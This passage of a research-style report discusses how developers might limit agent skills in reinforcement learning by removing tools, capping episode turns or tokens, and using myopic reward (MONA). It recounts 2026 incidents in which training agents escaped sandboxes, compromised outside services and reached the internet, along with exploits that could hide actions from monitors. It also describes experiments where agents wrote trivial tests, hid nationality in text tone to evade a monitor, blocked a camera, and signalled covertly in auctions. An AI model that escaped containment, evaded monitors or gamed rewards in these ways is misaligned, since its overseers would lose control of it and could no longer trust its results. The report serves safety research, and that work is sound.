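The strictest version removes all tools from RL. Training would consist of mathematics with checkable answers, formal proofs, science questions and single-answer programming, where a grader runs the code after the model has finished. The model could not test a guess partway through a problem. It would also use tools poorly if a customer supplied them later, as R1 did. A grader that runs model-written code needs a secure environment even though the model has no tools. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for anything that executes model-written code, and for software that a model's output could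 compromise during processing.

The strict version also saves some compute. OpenAI now monitors all RL training and evaluation with tools for its models that are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Training without tools would avoid most of that overhead.

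A middle version keeps a calculator and search over a fixed, offline collection of documents. Neither tool changes anything outside the model's own context, so one call can't alter what the next one works with. This would recover much of what tools add to exact calculation and factual questions. A Python interpreter is harder to classify. It is a powerful calculator if every call starts afresh, with no files and no network, but it becomes a terminal if files survive between calls, because the model can then keep notes and build a program in stages.

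Training a model with read-only tools still builds some agent skills. A model that needs forty searches to answer a question has to choose queries, drop searches that aren't working and decide when it has found enough. OpenAI's deep research product is an agent that works roughly this way. Training that allows only read-only tools therefore also needs a limit on the number of tool calls.

The weakest version of this restriction removes only computer-use environments and keeps terminals and repositories. This would make the model worse at office work in programs that have only a graphical interface. But it would do little to limit the model's ability to carry out long autonomous projects, because an agent with a terminal can often do by command what a person does by clicking. METR's tasks run through a command line, so a model restricted this way might have the same time horizon as the control.

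Of the three, the middle version seems the best choice for a developer who wants useful answers, and the strict version gives the clearest separation from agent work. Someone able to run RL on the weights would soon undo either one. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a model that failed 96% of simple simulated experiments completed more than a quarter of them after 200 updates. A frontier model would have much more to learn, but its stronger reasoning should help it find the first successful attempts that RL needs.

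### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in environments with tools because agents had escaped their test environments, not to build weaker agents.

OpenAI's first halt came in July, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents also compromised four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to its post of 18 August, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

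At that point, Anthropic held that it did not need such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that, according to the company, its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Because it chose which environments to pause by risk, a low-risk terminal exercise could presumably have continued while a hacking exercise stopped.

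By September, OpenAI had stopped giving its frontier models live internet access during training. On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet anyway by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and inference with tool use, broadly defined, for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October.

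OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), ties this halt to the escape on 20 September, but press accounts differ. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th, since OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The public learned of the pause then, so a reader could easily mistake the disclosure for the cause.

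OpenAI kept training agents after the restart. Its statement describes "an offline world", a cached version of the web in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep the browsers, computer-use tools and code environments that their training tasks need, and may communicate only with other authorised agents. OpenAI also says that neither training nor most evaluations need the live internet, which implies that it expects to produce equally skilled agents without it. The company has a strong commercial reason to want that skill, because many of its recent models power products such as Dots, an agent that browses and uses apps for customers.

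The pause itself depended on capable agents. OpenAI set teams of agents, running on its most cyber-capable models, to look for ways out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines, and a way for isolated agents to pass messages by timing how long a processor's cache took to load. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

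The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic also recently began restricting internet access for its newest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, names sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research.

All these measures limit what a model can access during training. A model that spends a month fixing servers in a sealed environment gets better at fixing servers, and it keeps that skill when a customer connects it to real ones. To limit the skill itself, OpenAI would have had to remove browsers, terminals and applications from the offline environments as well. An 11-day halt in that training might have slightly slowed the models' progress, but OpenAI has published no test of them before and after the halt.

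## Capping the length of reinforcement learning episodes

A developer who keeps some tool-use environments can still limit how long each attempt in them lasts. Every RL system has some such limit, and developers usually set it to save computing. *Connect the Dots* (2026), for example, trains agents to reach a goal on a map, and its prompts include the current step number, the maximum number of steps and the token limit for each response. A developer who wants a weak agent would set these limits low, so that the model gets no practice at long tasks.

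### Tokens, turns and minutes

A token cap limits how much the model may write. A model that reaches the cap in the middle of a chain of thought gives no answer and earns no reward. GRPO then favours the attempts that finished, so the model learns to write shorter chains, which is bad for hard mathematics. A chain of thought on a competition problem can be about as long as everything an agent writes during a software repair, so a cap low enough to stop the repair would also cut off the mathematical reasoning. People who train reasoning models try to set the cap high enough to avoid cutting off responses. *R-HORIZON* (2025), a study of long chains of reasoning, allowed 40,000 tokens per response in training to prevent truncation.

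A turn cap limits how many times the environment may reply. A proof takes one turn however long it is, so even a cap of one turn doesn't affect reasoning training. That cap does remove all practice at reading a result and responding to it. A cap of 20 turns would let a model practise reading a log, changing a setting and testing the fix, but not moving a company's database, which takes more turns.

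More thinking per turn does not fully make up for missing turns. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 family on 62 simulated website tasks, such as changing the address on a shop account, and it succeeded at 23.8% of them. When the scaffold asked the agent to check again each time it said it was done, the agent took more turns and its success rate rose to at least 28%. Making the agent think longer before each action raised the rate to only about 26%, and sampling several actions and taking a vote helped even less. Extra turns let the agent get new information from the website, while extra thinking only reorganises what it already has. The gain from extra turns is about three tasks out of 62, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

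The amount of work that fits under a wall-clock cap depends on how fast the chips generate text and how long the tools take to run, so the same cap allows more work whenever the hardware improves. A wall-clock cap also limits reasoning. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, a 42,000-token chain of thought takes 14 minutes, so a ten-minute cap would cut it off.

The developer could also cap the number of tokens the model reads. This would separate reasoning from agentic ability better than a cap on the tokens it writes, since an agent reads far more than a model solving a mathematics problem. But most of what an agent reads is its own history, which is sent back to it at every turn. A cap on reading therefore works as a rough cap on turns, and an agent that summarised its history could stay under the cap for much longer.

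### What a time limit teaches

An agent can learn opposite behaviours under the same cap, depending on how the training algorithm treats the last step. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows this with simulated robots and small puzzles. The agent tries to maximise its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms learn an estimate v(s) of the return still to come from a state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate for the old state towards r + γv(s′). Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

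When the time limit cuts an episode off, the developer can treat the cutoff as the true end, so the target is just the reward r and later rewards don't count. Or the developer can treat it as an interruption and keep the term γv(s′), which stands for the reward the agent would have earned by continuing.

One of the puzzles is a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move loses the agent one point, and an episode lasts at most three steps. An agent that knew the time left and treated the cutoff as the end of the task learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay put. An agent that bootstrapped at the cutoff learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere. A cell next to that goal is worth 49, so with γ at 0.99 the cell one step further away is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. The estimates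 spread outwards in this way, even to cells more than three steps from the goal.

A simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward showed the same contrast. When the robot was given the time left and the task ended at the limit, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments and fall over, a behaviour that Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". With bootstrapping, a robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

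Language models mostly learn under the first regime. GRPO compares the rewards of whole attempts and has no value estimate, so an attempt that reaches the cap earns whatever the check gives it at that moment. If the check gives nothing for unfinished work, the model learns to finish in time. If it gives partial credit, the grade partly substitutes for v(s′), since a half-built program earns reward for its progress. KLong's training gave partial credit, with a time limit that rose in stages and a judge that graded whatever code existed at the cutoff. A developer who wants the cap to discourage long projects should therefore give no credit for unfinished ones.

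Time limits can encourage agents to take risks near the end of an episode, though. In another of the 2018 puzzles, a car waits in a queue nine places from an exit. At each step, staying in the queue advances it one place with 50% probability, while overtaking advances it with 80% probability but carries a 10% risk of a crash. Overtaking is better with one place to go and one step left, and agents that knew the time left learned to take such risks as time ran out. A coding agent with a tight turn cap might similarly learn to skip the tests on its last turn. It would also have no reason to avoid damage that appears only after the episode ends.

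The time left is also easy to falsify. If a model has learned to read a counter like the one in *Connect the Dots*, a customer who controls the prompt can tell it that it is on step 3 of 2,000. One reason to keep the limit constant in training is that a model that has only seen a limit of 20 may respond badly to this. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent facing a constant limit can work out the time left by counting from the start of the episode, so hiding the counter would not stop a model that sees its own history from learning the deadline.

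### Evidence that short training does not stretch

A model that has only learned to finish short episodes may still do well on long ones, depending on how much of the long work is short work repeated. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1*, using text problems and no tools. They linked school word problems so that each one needs the answer to the one before. In their example, a babysitter earns 12 dollars an hour for 50 minutes. A wallet costs ten times what she earned, and the number of dollars its buyer still needs is the number of pages in a letter that someone sends to two friends twice a week. The answers are 10 dollars, 5 dollars and 1,040 pages a year, and only the last one earns reward.

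The starting model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. More training on single problems barely helped with chains. RL on single problems, using as much compute as the full course of chained training described below, raised single-problem accuracy to 86.8%, but it raised accuracy on two-problem chains only to 37.1% and on five-problem chains only from 3.6% to 3.9%.

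Motwani and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of reliability. Let s_j be the probability that everything is still correct after problem j. They write

s_j = p · σ_j · s_{j−1},

where p is the chance of solving a single problem and σ_j is the reliability of whatever else the model needs at that depth, such as keeping track of earlier results and putting them in the right place. Independent errors correspond to σ_j = 1 throughout. Putting their accuracies into the formula gives σ₂ = 0.351 / 0.828², or about 0.51, for the original model. After the extra RL on single problems, p had risen to 0.868 but σ₂ was 0.49. Practice on short problems had made the model better at short problems and left the linking skill where it was.

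Chaining might also make the problems themselves harder by filling them with awkward numbers. *R-HORIZON* avoids this by adding a fixed amount to each answer so that the next problem keeps its original number. Models still fell short on the chains. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025, which would give about 51% on chains of five if errors were independent. It solved 24.6% of the chains. Models often stopped after answering only some of the problems. But strong models sometimes come much closer to the prediction. On chains of five from AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 69.2%, against a predicted score of roughly 72%, though on AIME 2025 it solved 92.3% of single problems and 29.2% of chains.

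Two studies from October 2026 look at tool use, and both use supervised fine-tuning on correct actions instead of RL. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) built workflows in which an agent transforms tables by sorting, filtering and similar operations. At each step the agent sees the tables made so far and two candidate operations, and must issue the one that comes next. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on four-step workflows completed all 20 test workflows of that length, 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. The same model fine-tuned directly on sixteen-step workflows completed 17 of 20, so it was large enough to learn them.

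The other is the study by Dang and colleagues, whose models tended to stop too early after training on only the first 4,000 tokens of each record. The shorter training reduced how consistently the model solved tasks more than how many it could solve at all. The 4,000-token model solved 24 tasks at least once in eight attempts, against 29 for the 12,000-token model, but it solved only 4 tasks in six or more attempts, against 9. This loss of consistency matters more to a customer who needs reliability than to an attacker who can retry.

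### Evidence that it does stretch

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that some models could complete tasks much longer than those they had trained on. The researchers built versions of Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation that require the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Increasing the number of actions was enough to destabilise RL. Models rarely succeeded by chance on the longer versions, and when they did, the single reward gave little indication of which actions had led to success.

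Kim and colleagues then shortened the tasks in two ways, by letting one action cover several steps and by splitting the goal into subgoals. Training became more stable and performance on long tasks improved. Models trained on the shortened tasks could also often handle longer versions without further training, which the researchers call horizon generalization.

If this holds widely, a cap on episodes could make a model a better agent. Researchers outside language modelling already shorten horizons to improve their agents. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* studies offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions, and finds that many algorithms stall well below the best possible performance even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. It attributes this to horizons that are too long.

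*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* identifies the property that lets an agent trained only on nearby goals reach distant ones, which it calls invariance to planning. An agent has this property if it takes the same action when heading for a distant goal as when heading only for a waypoint along the route. A long journey is then a series of short ones the agent has already practised.

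### Why the results differ

A Sudoku grid shows every number placed so far, so the fortieth move takes much the same reasoning as the fourth. Similarly, the hopping robot's millionth hop is like its tenth. In these tasks, the current state contains everything the agent needs. In the chained word problems, by contrast, the model has to find its earlier answers in its own text, use them in the right place and avoid stopping early. The crafting game of Men and colleagues, in which models that had mastered short tasks failed at long ones, also requires early steps to serve a distant goal.

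Nie and colleagues have the most direct evidence that visibility matters more than length. They gave the model fine-tuned on four-step workflows a compact view, which hid the contents of every table except those the next operation needed. With the number of steps unchanged, its score rose from 5 to 20 out of 20 on eight-step workflows and from 0 to 18 out of 20 on sixteen-step ones. The model had evidently learned how to choose an operation but was confused by the accumulated tables.

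The compact view gave the model some help, because the evaluation software selected what to show based on which operation came next. An ordinary program could do the same in these workflows, where only one unfinished operation ever has its inputs ready, but no simple program can do it for a company's codebase. The results also depend on the task. In each of three training runs on the workflows, models fine-tuned on the compact view of sixteen-step tasks completed 50 of 50 in that view and none of 50 in the full view. In a simulated science environment, however, compact training improved the accuracy of individual actions in both views.

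Model size also matters. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with no special training on the workflows completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step tasks in the full view. The failures that look encouraging in a 1.7-billion-parameter model may therefore be mostly gone at 27 billion parameters, well below frontier size.

Caps also differ in what counts as a step. Kim and colleagues shortened their tasks partly by combining several steps into one action, and a model under a turn cap can do the same. If each turn may contain a script of 50 commands, a cap of 20 turns allows 1,000 commands, and a model that earns reward only when it finishes in time has an incentive to write long scripts. The prompt in *Connect the Dots* requires exactly one action per step, which rules out listing several actions at once. But in a terminal, one action can run a program the model wrote earlier, and that program can do any amount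 of work. A useful cap would count commands and changes to the environment as well as messages.

The effect of short training also depends on whether it includes any linked problems. In the *h1* experiments, training on single problems taught the model almost nothing about solving chains. Training that included chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 20.1% to 28.6% and on chains of five from 3.6% to 6.3%, although the model had never practised either length. Training up to chains of three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. If tool use behaves similarly, a cap of one turn is far stricter than a cap of five, because a model with five turns already practises using one result to choose the next action.

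### Lengthening the chain in stages

The full *h1* method starts with single problems and adds one link at a time, with 200 updates at each length up to five. Accuracy rose from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five and from 35.1% to 58.5% on pairs. In the formula above, σ₂ rose from about 0.51 to 0.79 while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86, so most of the improvement was in linking. On chains of six to eight problems, which were not in the training data, accuracy rose from almost zero to between 2% and 4%. These scores are low and the model is small, but the advantage over RL on single problems persisted when Motwani and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts per problem. They take this as evidence that the model learned something new rather than just using an existing skill more often.

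The order of training was essential. With the same compute, training only on chains of five left accuracy on those chains at 1.5%, below the starting point, and training on a random mix of lengths reduced it to zero.

Motwani and colleagues also explain why, using a simplified model in which each depth has its own skill. Only a fully correct chain earns reward, so the training signal's strength relative to its noise is proportional to N · s_h, where N is the number of attempts behind each update and s_h is the chance of completing a chain of length h. If every link works half the time, a ten-link chain succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and N has to grow exponentially with chain length. In staged training, the earlier links are already reliable when a new one is added, so nearly every failure is informative about the new link. For a ten-link chain to succeed half the time, each link must work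 about 93% of the time. The number of attempts needed per update is then proportional to the inverse of the remaining 7% error, which is about 15 instead of 1,024. In general, this number grows linearly with chain length.

A developer who limits episodes to a single turn but trains on chained problems still teaches the model to track its own intermediate results over a long piece of work, because the whole chain fits inside one answer. Nobody has measured how much of that skill would carry over if someone later connected the model to tools.

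The same staged approach works for turn limits. Besides prompting their web agent to check again, Shen and colleagues trained it with a turn limit that rose gradually, so that it first learned to finish tasks efficiently and then to explore and backtrack. After training on more than 100,000 generated tasks, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 9 points higher on one web benchmark and 8 points higher on another. A model released after training with a low turn cap has in effect completed the first stage, and anyone with the weights can carry out the rest.

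Dang and colleagues found something similar for imitation learning. A model trained first on the short beginnings of agent records, and then on selected continuations of up to 16,000 tokens, completed 126 attempts, against 110 for a model trained on the long records throughout. The two-stage method still led to 122 completed attempts with only half the long data. These results suggest that truncated training prepares a model well for longer training, rather than hindering it as a developer might have hoped.

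A customer without the model's weights can instead split the work between a planner and an executor. In *HiMAC* (2026), the planner gives the executor one subgoal at a time, and the executor signals when it has finished each one. When a fixed number of steps per subgoal replaced that signal, the executor either ran out of steps before finishing or kept going afterward, which wasted steps and risked mistakes. An agent that had learned to finish within a turn cap would be well suited to the executor's job. However, *HiMAC* trained both parts with RL and found that methods relying on prompts alone performed much worse, so a customer who only writes prompts would probably get a weaker result.

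### What long chains do for reasoning

A cautious developer could respond by removing chained problems from the reasoning training as well. How much this would weaken ordinary reasoning depends on how much chained problems improve it. *R-HORIZON* used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, either on single mathematics problems or on chains of them, and rewarded only the last answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column averages AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two easier competition sets, all in their ordinary single-problem form.

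| Training problems | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, pairs | MATH500, chains of eight | Average, four single-problem tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 66.4 |
| Single | 57.9 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 74.3 |
| Chains of two | 65.4 | 34.1 | 21.4 | 76.1 |
| Chains of four | 62.9 | 34.8 | 50.6 | 73.7 |

RL on single problems improved the model on single problems but barely improved it on pairs, which agrees with *h1*. Training on pairs doubled the score on pairs and also raised the ordinary AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, or a little over two of the competition's 30 problems. On the other three ordinary tests, the two models scored within two points of each other. Training on chains of four gave a slightly lower average on the ordinary tests than training on single problems. Going by this experiment, a developer who left out chained problems would lose little on questions with short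 solutions, but the model would be much worse when one result has to feed into the next, as in a long proof built from lemmas.

The training also changed how the model used its tokens. Reasoning models tend to use too many on the first problems in a chain, and even DeepSeek-R1 did. The chained training led the model to give shorter responses to several problems at once, divide its tokens more sensibly and look back further to check earlier answers, which are abilities an agent with a fixed budget also needs.

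In *h1*, training on chains of school problems improved results on harder mathematics. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, which is still only about three problems out of 30, compared with 6.9% after RL on single problems. Its score on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while RL on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Scores on a geometry test and a simulated game fell slightly.

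*Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (2026) measures how the computing needed for RL grows with the depth of a proof, meaning the number of steps it needs. Its test framework, ScaleLogic, generates logic puzzles and lets researchers set the depth separately from the richness of the logic, which ranges from plain if-then rules up to rules with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". The computing needed to master a depth D grew as D^γ, with γ between 1.04 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the computing in the simplest case and multiplies it by about six in the richest. Raising the depth in stages made training substantially more efficient here too.

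Training on the richer logics improved scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests by up to 10.66 points, more than training on the simpler ones. The developer could compromise by training on problems that are logically rich but not very deep, though the experiment doesn't settle whether that would work. In a public discussion of the paper, one of its researchers agreed that a tighter test would hold depth and proof size constant and vary only the logic.

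### A verdict on each cap

A token cap damages reasoning and hardly restrains agents. Nie and colleagues' agents had at most 160 tokens for each tool call, so a limit of several thousand tokens per response would never affect them. But it would cut off the long chains of thought that hard mathematics needs. A limit on the total tokens written in an episode would affect agents only if it were lower than what reasoners use. The sensible setting is a cap high enough that almost no correct answer reaches it.

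Capping the wall-clock time of an episode is a weak way to delay strong autonomous agency. The cap limits the use of slow tools more than it limits long projects, and faster hardware lets a model do more within the same time. A cap of only a few minutes can also damage reasoning. Time caps are best used to stop runs that have hung.

A turn cap is the only one of these limits that restricts agentic ability while leaving single-answer reasoning intact. The strictest cap is a single turn. *R-HORIZON* found that many trained reasoning models could no longer call tools at all, which suggests that a model trained only on single turns starts out as a poor agent. A developer who needs tool use and therefore allows a few turns should keep the cap constant, count commands as well as messages, and give no reward for unfinished work.

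Even then, a cap would probably only delay a model's progress on long tasks. The models that failed to extend their skills to longer tasks mostly had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while a 27-billion-parameter model completed most of the sixteen-step workflows without special training. Raising the limit in stages is also the standard way to teach long tasks. No published experiment has put a turn cap on a frontier model and then tried to remove its effect. KLong's fine-tuning on long records made its attempts several times longer, which gives some idea of how quickly a determined developer could undo a cap.

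## Rewarding single steps instead of whole tasks

Instead of capping episode length, a developer can keep the task at full length and change which actions earn credit for the result. Ordinary RL credits early actions with the final reward, so the model learns to take steps for what they will bring later. Under myopic reward, each step earns credit only for what that step achieves.

### The two objectives

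Suppose an episode has T steps and the model receives reward r_i for its action at step i. Ordinary RL trains the model to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T,

where γ is the discount on later rewards. GRPO, which gives a whole attempt one score, corresponds to γ = 1. Setting γ to zero removes every term except the first, so the model learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

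r_i.

Many useful actions receive no reward by themselves. When a model repairs a web server, the check rewards the model only if the page loads at the end. With the discount factor γ set to zero, that reward doesn't count toward earlier steps, so training never makes the model more likely to read the server's log.

### Replacing later rewards with an overseer's judgement

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which trains such steps without giving them credit for later rewards. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs two or more steps to earn high reward in a way the developer would reject if they understood it. For example, an agent might first weaken the check that will later grade its work.

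MONA trains each step on r_i + A_i, where r_i is the step's immediate reward and the approval A_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule, and must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In an example with invented rewards, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The test grader checks only that the tests are correct, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 1.0. The program earns the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, which is 0.4 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones. An overseer who expects thorough tests to help more gives them an approval score of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2.

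| Signal that trains the test-writing step | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, γ = 1 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Current reward only, γ = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MONA | 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Ordinary RL with the same approval added | 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 | 1.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 |

Ordinary RL favours trivial tests at any γ above zero. The current reward alone gives the agent no reason to prefer trivial tests to thorough ones, or the reverse. MONA favours thorough tests because it both adds the approval and drops the later reward. Adding the approval to ordinary RL would not be enough, because the later reward from trivial tests exactly cancels it. The program-writing step still trains on its own reward, so the agent also learns to write programs that pass the thorough tests. Its measured total would then be 1.4, which looks worse than the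 cheating agent's 2.0.

### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran a full version of this example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, using 649 problems for training and 500 more for evaluation. A frozen copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and this grade also served as the approval. They prompted the agent to act as a bad programmer, because the model was otherwise too good at such problems for RL to improve it.

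Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how they assigned credit. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher on the tests it had written, and the MONA agent scored higher on tests the researchers had held back.

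In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. In the synthetic data, cash flow predicted the right decision in 70% of cases and nationality predicted it in every case. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

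The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary RL agent scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone and then act on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary RL agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary RL agent still hid the information. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before RL began, which would mean the hiding did not depend on the monitor's penalty.

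The third environment is a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both boxes. The researchers computed the best behaviour for agents that optimised over different numbers of steps. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box as intended, but with a long horizon it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

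In another experiment on the grid, a neural network that began by always blocking the camera unlearned the trick when trained with MONA. So MONA does more than keep an agent from finding a hack. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely optimise over more steps, but on a real task a developer would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment that gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such deals, including by hiding signals in their opening bids, but under both methods they ended up bidding to their limits. The successful experiments used environments built to bring out reward hacking, and those with language models lasted only two steps.

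### Which incentives remain

Farquhar and colleagues also analysed the two objectives with a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to something that training maximises. Under ordinary RL, an action affects the present state, which affects all later states and rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, the training signal for an action contains only the current reward and approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the state they depend on, but not later states or rewards.

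An agent rewarded for single steps can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is a good one, or by cheating within a step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test, until a penalty on long programs removed the advantage. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can catch such cheating more easily than a scheme spread over many steps.

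Farquhar, Lindner and Shah do not claim that MONA guarantees safety. In a blog post also called *MONA*, they point out that steps that look best to people individually might still add up to a harmful plan. A model could also acquire goals that differ from its reward, reason about them while working, and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them in later steps. RL would give it no incentive to do this, but it might do it anyway.

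### Approval that depends on results

The protection fails if the overseer bases approval on what actually happens next. If the overseer in the invented example finishes the task after each set of tests and uses the result as the approval, the approval becomes 0.4 for thorough tests and 1.0 for trivial ones. MONA's totals then become 1.4 and 2.0, the same as in ordinary RL.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version in the loan environment. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the correctness of that decision served as approval for the rewritten application. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its text, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The agent exploited the frozen model's habits because it had no future self to cooperate with.

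MONA recommends that an overseer predict how useful an action will be without watching what the agent does afterwards. Asking how the overseer would finish the task themselves is safer but more restrictive, since it rejects any plan the overseer could not carry out. Handing the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect the agent to score well and raise the approval without telling anyone why. LawZero's consequence invariance is stricter than all of these because it also forbids rewarding a step for its own immediate results, which MONA allows.

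A computer-use agent needs some feedback from its environment. A reply under the post by Farquhar and colleagues recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, to avoid simple mistakes. It also suggests that a step should cover perhaps a hundred clicks and keystrokes rather than one.

### Replications and extensions

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), but it covers only the grid, where Heath reran the exact computation after repackaging the published code. Heath also confirmed the original neural network results, but only from the result files that came with the code, so this check doesn't independently confirm the training result. In those files, ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA never blocked it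 and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated how likely each action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to lead to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most results come from a single run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The hack classifier also needs labelled examples of the hack, whereas part of MONA's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to recognise hacks.

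Elsewhere, researchers appear to have cited MONA more than they have tested it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists it as a remedy for deception by agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a different remedy and leaves hacking over multiple turns to future work.

Step rewards that ignore results can encourage unnecessary steps. *OpenReward* (2025) trains models that use tools to grade long answers. Rewarding tool use whether or not the final grade was right made the models search far too much, while rewarding only the final grade made them search too little. The solution was to reward tool use only when the final grade was correct. MONA rules this out because the reward would depend on the outcome, so its overseer has to recognise pointless searches without using the final result.

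### Removing an incentive without removing an ability

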